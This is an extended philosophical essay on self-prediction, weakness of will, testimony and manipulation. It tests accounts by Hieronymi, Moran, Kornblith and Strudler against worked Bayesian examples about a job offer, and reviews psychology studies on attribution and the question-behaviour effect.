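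Procrastinate could change the prediction, for example by making a bet that he will lose if the review is late, or he could decline the invitation. Either way, he treats his later decision as if somebody else were going to make it. Hieronymi regards this as an ordinary kind of weakness of will, in which a person cannot count on her future self. She therefore disagrees with Marušić's suggestion that such a person should treat the evidence as a sign of difficulty. Writing the review may be the easiest course for Procrastinate, but he cannot rely on himself to do it.

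If he simply resolved more firmly to write it, he would put the editor at risk. Hieronymi thinks that defying a prediction makes more sense for Oedipus, who learned he was fated to kill his father. His resolve never weakened, and the Fates had to deceive him to make the prophecy come true.

Hieronymi also thinks that fewer of these people are in bad faith than one might suppose. Someone is in bad faith if he pretends that a prediction will settle what he does without any decision from him. Sartre described a gambler who makes the opposite mistake. He treats his decision to stop as a guarantee that he won't gamble later, although he has to keep sticking to it. Pierre makes neither mistake, because he knows that he is the one betraying his friend.

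White objects that Pierre treats his own disloyalty as an opportunity. Hieronymi points out that Pierre also uses his weakness as a reason to tell the secret in the variant, where doing so seems acceptable. She locates the problem in his other reasons. He thinks it would be wrong to betray his friend later for the sake of popularity, but he avoids doing so by betraying his friend now for the same sort of reason. Her account explains the difference between the two cases without requiring a view about how people should regard their own faults.

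Sometimes a person finds no way to avoid the temptation or limit the harm. She then has to decide, and she may choose something she believes she has most reason not to do. Hieronymi considers this ordinary weakness of will and thinks it is no more puzzling when the person foresaw it.

### Other people's faults

One might object that these rules let us plan around other people's faults but not our own. On Marušić's view, a doctor may predict that her patient will start smoking again, but the patient should not. Under White's rule, an editor who knows about Procrastinate's habits may invite someone else because she would enjoy working with that person more, but Procrastinate may not decline on the grounds that he would enjoy his weekends more. The evidence about the smoker and Procrastinate is the same whoever considers it.

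The objection is hard for Marušić to answer. Vavova argues that if ignoring the evidence were a way of respecting someone's agency, the doctor would have to ignore it too. Marušić can reply that only the smoker can decide not to smoke. But the smoker cannot make next month's decisions tonight, just as White's caller cannot settle in advance what she will say to her mother. The smoker has more influence over those decisions than his doctor does, but he still has to plan for the possibility that he will make them badly.

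White's rule is easier to defend because it lets people plan around their own faults by sending an email, declining an invitation or revealing a secret before it can do more harm. It prevents them only from using those faults to gain something they would otherwise have had to give up. The editor who asks someone else withholds nothing she owes Procrastinate, but Pierre owes his friend silence. Learning that another friend was about to reveal the secret would not release him from that obligation or entitle him to tell it first for a laugh.

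## When testimony about one's conduct informs and when it manipulates

A friend tells Ruth, "You'll take the job." So does Dennis, a colleague who hopes to get her office when she leaves. The friend has thought about what Ruth is likely to do, whereas Dennis would say so whatever he expected.

### What "you will take it" can convey

By making a remark like this, Ruth's friend can give her evidence, advise her, put pressure on her, or do all three at once. The evidence may be about Ruth herself, if he has noticed that she no longer makes plans for next year, or about her situation, if he has heard that her current employer is going to cut her post.

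People also say "You'll take it, of course" about an offer they think is worth taking. Suppose the job is worth 10 to Ruth if it suits her and −10 if it does not, and staying is worth 2. She gives it an even chance of suiting her, so taking it has an expected utility of 0 and she should stay. But her friend used to work for the same firm, and she thinks he would recommend the job with probability 0.8 if it suited her and 0.3 if it did not. His recommendation raises her credence that the job suits her to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15), or about 0.73. Taking it is then worth about 4.5, so she should take it.

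Now suppose Ruth's friend knows nothing about the firm but makes his remark at dinner in front of her parents, who are delighted. If disappointing them would lower the value of staying by 3, staying is now worth only −1. She has learned nothing about the job, which is still worth 0, but she should now take it because her friend has made refusing worse.

Both the advice and the pressure bear on "Shall I take the job?", whereas evidence about Ruth's habits bears on "Will I?"

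### How much a speaker's words reveal

Suppose Ruth begins with a credence of 0.5 that she will take the job. (A defender of the exclusion thesis can give this credence to her sister instead.) Write A for her taking the job and S for someone's saying that she will. *Bayes' theorem* gives the credence she should have after hearing the remark:

P(A | S) = P(S | A) × P(A) / [P(S | A) × P(A) + P(S | not-A) × P(not-A)].

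Her friend is a fairly good judge of her. He says that she will take the job with a probability of 0.9 if she is going to and 0.2 if she is not. Her credence should therefore rise to

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

Dennis says it with a probability of 0.9 either way, so her credence should stay at

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5.

The result depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, so a more reserved friend, who would say it with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.1, would be just as informative. Silence can be informative too. If Ruth asked her friend and he declined to say that she would take the job, her credence should fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.4), or about 0.11, but Dennis's silence should not change her credence.

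Dennis therefore has an interest in seeming like her friend. If Ruth thinks there is an even chance that he is as honest and perceptive as her friend, she should put the probability that he would make the remark if she were not going to take the job at 0.55. Her credence that she will take it then rises to about 0.62. If she is sure that he is like her friend, it rises to 0.82.

These probabilities describe how each speaker's remark depends on what Ruth would do if nobody said anything to her, but the remark may also change what she does. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in her position would take the job without hearing a prediction, and that hearing one persuades a fifth of the other 50 and discourages nobody.

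| | Friend | Dennis |
|---|---|---|
| People who hear the prediction | 55 | 90 |
| Those who would have taken the job anyway | 45 | 45 |
| Those who take it because of the prediction | 2 | 9 |
| Share of hearers who take it | 85% | 60% |

If Ruth knows about this effect, her credence after hearing Dennis should be 0.6, although he has revealed nothing about what she was going to do. His remark might have influenced her because she wants to please him, because it led her to imagine herself in the new city, or because she mistook his confidence for a sign that he knows something. Someone who recorded his predictions would find that 60% of the people he spoke to took the job, compared with 50% of the others, and might credit him with some insight into people.

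### Moran on giving one's word

Richard Moran, whose work on transparency Liu and Price used to defend the exclusion thesis, thinks that treating a speaker's words as evidence misses something important about being told things. An example from Kant, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, illustrates his point. Someone who packs a suitcase in front of another person, with no plan to leave, deliberately gives misleading evidence that he is going away, but he does not ask anyone to believe him. If he says "I am leaving town", he asks to be believed and takes responsibility for the truth of what he says.

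In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran argues that this responsibility gives the hearer a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. *Understanding that We're Getting Told*, a response to him, describes how he likens telling to sketching rather than photographing. A photograph of a park is evidence of what was there whatever the photographer believed, but a sketch is a reason to believe something only because of what the person who drew it believed and intended. Hinchman (2005) defends a similar view in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, that a speaker gives the hearer a reason to believe him by inviting her trust.

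Moran (2005), in *Problems of Sincerity*, adds the example of an apology. A man's face and behaviour may make it clear that he is sorry, yet the person he hurt may still want him to say so. She would learn nothing new about how he feels, but he would be acknowledging the feeling to her. Moran thinks something similar happens when a speaker tells someone a fact. The speaker offers to answer for it, and the hearer can ask him to explain or justify it. A liar therefore cannot excuse himself by saying he only provided evidence of his beliefs and left his audience to draw their own conclusions.

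Suppose Ruth notices that her friend has been looking up trains to the new city. This is good evidence that he expects her to move, but he has not told her anything. If he says "You'll take the job", he has to be ready to say why he thinks so. He also has to mean it as a prediction because, on Moran's view, the speaker decides whether his words count as a prediction, a promise or a hypothesis.

But the friend can answer only for his judgement of Ruth. He can't make his prediction true, as he could if he had promised to do something himself. If someone asked Ruth whether the last train had gone, she could say that her friend had told her so and refer further questions to him. It would be odd to give the same answer about whether she will take the job to her employer, who wants her to decide. Hieronymi, who uses the example of a trusted friend's prediction, credits Moran with the point that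 another person's say-so can bear on what will happen without being well described as evidence. Whether or not we call it evidence, the friend's prediction does not give Ruth a reason to take the job.

Moran recognises that some assertions do not depend on trust. Someone who guides a student through a proof wants her to see for herself that each step is correct, so it doesn't matter whether he believes the proof himself. Ruth's friend might say "You'll take it" and then remind her of the salary and of how bored she is. If those reasons convince her, she need not rely on his word, and his remark works as advice even if she has no opinion about whether he is a good judge of her.

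A sincere friend can also be mistaken about his own mind. Moran points out that a person speaks sincerely if he says what he takes himself to believe, which may not be what he believes. Ruth's friend might mistake his wish that she go for an expectation that she will. He would not be lying, but his remark would be less informative than he supposed.

### Kornblith's defence of treating people as evidence

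The American philosopher Hilary Kornblith thinks that Moran and Hinchman have drawn the wrong lesson from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. In 1962 Strawson distinguished the *participant attitude*, which we take when we feel resentment, gratitude or forgiveness towards someone, from the *objective attitude*, which we take when we think of a person as someone to manage, treat or predict. Philosophers influenced by Strawson worry that if Ruth treats her friend's words as evidence, she is treating him as an object, and that if she treats her own conduct as evidence, she is denying that it is up to her.

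Kornblith, in *Against Strawsonian Epistemology*, replies with examples from his own life. When his wife says that she will be late for dinner, he believes her without reviewing her record. But his belief rests on decades of evidence that she tells the truth, even if he never thinks about it. He has a friend, Jerry, who is reliable about most things but exaggerates his children's achievements. Kornblith discounts what Jerry says about them without having to think it through, and remains fond of him. He argues that we could not respond so differently to different people unless we were relying on evidence about them.

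Kornblith says the same about evidence concerning oneself. Moran thought that people who know their beliefs only from evidence are estranged from them. Kornblith answers that some estrangement is healthy. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who tended to prefer whichever pair of tights was on the right but explained their choice by the quality of the tights. A shopper who learned this about herself could no longer stand by her judgement, and Kornblith thinks she would be better off for it. If she learned instead that the quality had persuaded her, the same kind of evidence would support her belief that she chooses for good reasons.

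Kornblith also applies this to promises, arguing against Marušić. Ibrahim asks Mary, who has often tried to give up smoking, to promise to quit, and then asks how he can know that she will succeed this time. If she answers only that she has given her word, he has good reason to worry. She would reassure him more by saying that the promise gives her an added reason to stop, and that similar promises have helped her before. To say this, she has to consider how she is likely to behave. If the evidence showed that she was powerless to stop, it would only reveal a loss of agency that her addiction had caused.

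This is a convincing defence of Ruth's calculation. She can use her friend's record to estimate what she will do, and an estimate of 0.82 doesn't imply that she won't decide for herself. His prediction could even help her decide. If he says, "You'll take it, because you always say yes to whoever asked last", he gives her a reason to ask whether she really wants the job or just finds it hard to refuse.

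Kornblith's account explains less well why Ruth could reproach her friend. An equally accurate phone app would raise her credence just as much. If the app's answers turned out to be guesses, she would stop using it, but if her friend had been guessing, she could also complain that he had spoken as though he knew. Kornblith can reply that her complaint is about how friends should treat each other and does not affect how far she should have believed him. Kornblith seems right about her credence, since an assurance from someone who is usually wrong gives her little reason to believe it. But Moran's account explains what is wrong with Dennis's remark, because Dennis invites Ruth to rely on a judgement he has not made.

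### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and from coercion, but they disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups their accounts under three headings. We can test these accounts on three remarks. Ruth's friend sincerely predicts that she will take the job. Dennis predicts the same thing to get her to leave. On another occasion, Dennis truthfully tells her that the new firm has a much better pension, which she had overlooked, but he does so only because he wants her office.

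Some philosophers say that manipulation *bypasses reason*. If this means that manipulation does not engage a person's reasoning at all, as in popular stories about subliminal advertising, the definition leaves out nearly everything people ordinarily call manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Others, such as Radim Belohrad, say that the manipulator hides his real intention. Neither definition easily covers a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone, since they know exactly what he wants and how he is trying to get it.

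On the *trickery* account, a manipulator tries to give someone a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or a bad reason disguised as a good one. This fits Iago, who makes Othello jealous without cause, but not nagging or emotional blackmail, which can work even when the target makes no mistake. Supporters of the account disagree about whether the manipulator must himself think that the belief or reason is faulty. If he need not, a friend who sincerely makes a bad prediction comes uncomfortably close to being a manipulator.

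The *pressure* account covers nagging and blackmail. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who is not convinced he should take a drug but agrees because refusing would upset his doctor. The doctor has not coerced him, since he could refuse, but she has made refusing awkward. Most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation, because someone can also mislead a person without pressuring her.

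| What manipulation involves | Friend's sincere prediction | Dennis's prediction | Dennis's advice about the pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if Ruth cannot easily see how it affects her | No |
| Hidden intention | No | Yes | Yes, if he pretends to be thinking of her interests |
| Trickery | No | Yes, because he wants her to think he has grounds for it | No, unless he misleads her by leaving something out |
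| Pressure | No, unless it makes declining harder | Only if it makes declining harder | No |

The pension is the most difficult case. Dennis hides a selfish motive, but he gives Ruth a good reason to take the job, and she can check that reason. He seems self-interested rather than manipulative, which counts against defining manipulation by hidden intentions. He would be manipulating her if he mentioned the pension to distract her from the firm's plan to close its office in the new city.

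Dennis's prediction may be manipulative even if the job is the best choice for Ruth. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulation interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, and can lead her to do the right thing for the wrong reason. If Ruth accepts because Dennis has made her feel the matter is already settled, her reason for accepting is not the salary or her sister.

Dennis might say that he could hardly avoid influencing her, since his silence would also have affected her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a man on a crowded underground train, who is bound to bump into other passengers but is not thereby entitled to bump a rival for a job off the train to make her late for her interview. The same reasoning applies when more than one announcement would be self-consistent. If Ruth's friend would be right whether he announced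 a 20% chance or an 80% chance, he cannot justify announcing 80% to get his own way just by saying that it will prove accurate.

### Whether the remark would survive disclosure

Alan Strudler suggested that a person is manipulated if a chain of events "has the desired effect only because the person is unaware of that chain". This suggests testing a prediction by asking whether it would still move Ruth if she knew why the speaker had made it and how it worked.

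Her friend's prediction passes, because her credence should stay at 0.82 if she learns that he based it on her past choices. Dennis's prediction fails if it moved her by making her think he had some insight, because her credence should return to 0.5 once she learns that he would have said it anyway. Dennis's advice about the pension passes, because the pension is just as good whatever his motive was. If she could not check the figures, she would have to consider whether he would lie to get her office.

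The test also explains why encouragement can be innocent. A coach may tell every runner "You'll finish" because confidence helps people keep going. A runner who knows this learns nothing about her chances from the coach's words, but they may still encourage her, and she may want to hear them.

But a remark can pass the test and still be manipulative. If Dennis says he will sulk unless Ruth takes the job, his threat works only because she understands it. A surgeon may cite an operation's 90% survival rate rather than its 10% fatality rate because more patients then agree to it. If a patient knew about this effect and still felt it, the remark would pass the test, although the surgeon might be exploiting a quirk in the patient's reasoning. Strudler allowed for such cases, because he offered his description as a sufficient condition for manipulation, not a complete definition.

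It may not be sufficient either. Suppose Ruth dislikes Dennis so much that she would turn down the job if she knew he wanted her to take it. His true remark about the pension then has the effect he wants only because she does not know his motive, but if she knew it, her spite would lead her astray. One could instead ask whether she would still have a *good reason* to be moved by the remark if she knew everything about it. She would still have good reason to care about the pension, but no reason to let Dennis's prediction change her estimate of what she will do. With this change, we can also use the test to condemn the surgeon's choice of words, but we then need a separate account of what counts as a good reason.

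### Telling children that they are tidy

*Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior* (Miller, Brickman and Bolen, 1975) reports two experiments that compared describing children with telling them what to do. In the first, the researchers tried to teach fifth graders, about ten years old, not to litter and to clean up after others. They repeatedly told one group that they *were* neat and tidy, told another that they *should be*, and told a control group neither. Describing the children as tidy changed their behaviour considerably more than telling them to be tidy. According to a Macmillan textbook, the children described as tidy increased their use of the wastebasket the most, and the researchers held the delayed tests several weeks after the first ones.

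The second experiment tested mathematics with second graders, who are about seven. Some heard repeatedly that they had the ability to do well, and others that they had the motivation. Both messages worked better than comparable persuasion or no treatment. Children who were only rewarded for working on problems also did well, so praise may explain part of the result.

"You are tidy" implies a prediction. The researchers spoke to the children much as Dennis speaks to Ruth, because they chose the description for the whole group and would have used it whatever any one child was like. The description was therefore poor evidence about any one child, but it became truer as the children changed their behaviour.

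Miller, Brickman and Bolen suggest that persuasion often does badly because it implies that the person is not already as she should be, while a description "disguises persuasive intent". If they are right about the disguise, the method depends on the children not knowing why the adults described them that way, so it fails Strudler's test. But the children may also have enjoyed the compliment or wanted to live up to it, and either reaction could persist after the adults explained their purpose. To test this, researchers would need to add a group that heard both the description and the reason for it.

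Other research supports part of their explanation, that open pressure can backfire. In three experiments with 390 children at public swimming pools, Reich and Robertson (1979, *Reactance and Norm Appeal in Anti-Littering Messages*) found that messages ordering children not to litter led to more littering than messages appealing to social norms. These experiments do not replicate the classroom result, because they compared commands with appeals to norms, not with descriptions of the children.

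### Asking people to predict themselves

Researchers have tested self-prediction much more often. In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman published evidence that asking people whether they will do something can change whether they do it. People who predict their own behaviour too favourably may then behave more as they predicted, so Sherman called these errors "self-erasing". He suggested that people who predict an act form a mental script for it, which they recall when they have the chance to act.

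Later researchers call this the *question–behaviour effect*. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which 26% of students who had answered a question about their intention to exercise reported exercising two months later, compared with 14% of those who had not. The paper also combines 116 published tests and finds a small average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. By a common conversion, if half of people would do something without being asked about it, about 61% would do it after being asked. This is close to the effect in the earlier table, where a prediction persuades a fifth of those who would otherwise have declined.

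The true effect may be smaller, because researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that does not. A more recent analysis of 43 studies of health-related behaviour, with 104,388 participants, found signs of this bias and an average effect of only 0.06 standard deviations, which would raise a rate of 50% to about 53%. The two averages are not directly comparable, since the larger one also covers shopping and acts such as giving blood.

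It is also unclear why the effect occurs. One explanation is that a question brings a person's existing attitude to mind, so it should encourage people who favour the act and may discourage those who do not. Another is that people notice they have not been behaving as they think they should, and change to feel less uncomfortable about it. Wood and colleagues found little support for either explanation, or for those based on imagining the act, such as Sherman's. They often had to test these ideas indirectly, for example by rating how uncomfortable participants were likely to have felt.

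Transparency may explain some of these cases more simply. A student asked "Will you exercise?" may answer by considering whether to exercise, and so make a decision she would not otherwise have made. Her answer would then express an intention, even if the researcher recorded it as a prediction. If so, the question would pass Strudler's test, because she could learn that it had prompted her to decide and still think she had decided well. The experiments do not show how often this happened.

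The effect was larger among students and for acts that were easy, socially desirable and not very risky. These results give little reason to think that Dennis could get Ruth to move to another city just by asking whether she will. They also do not measure the effect of Dennis telling her that she will, since the participants made their own predictions.
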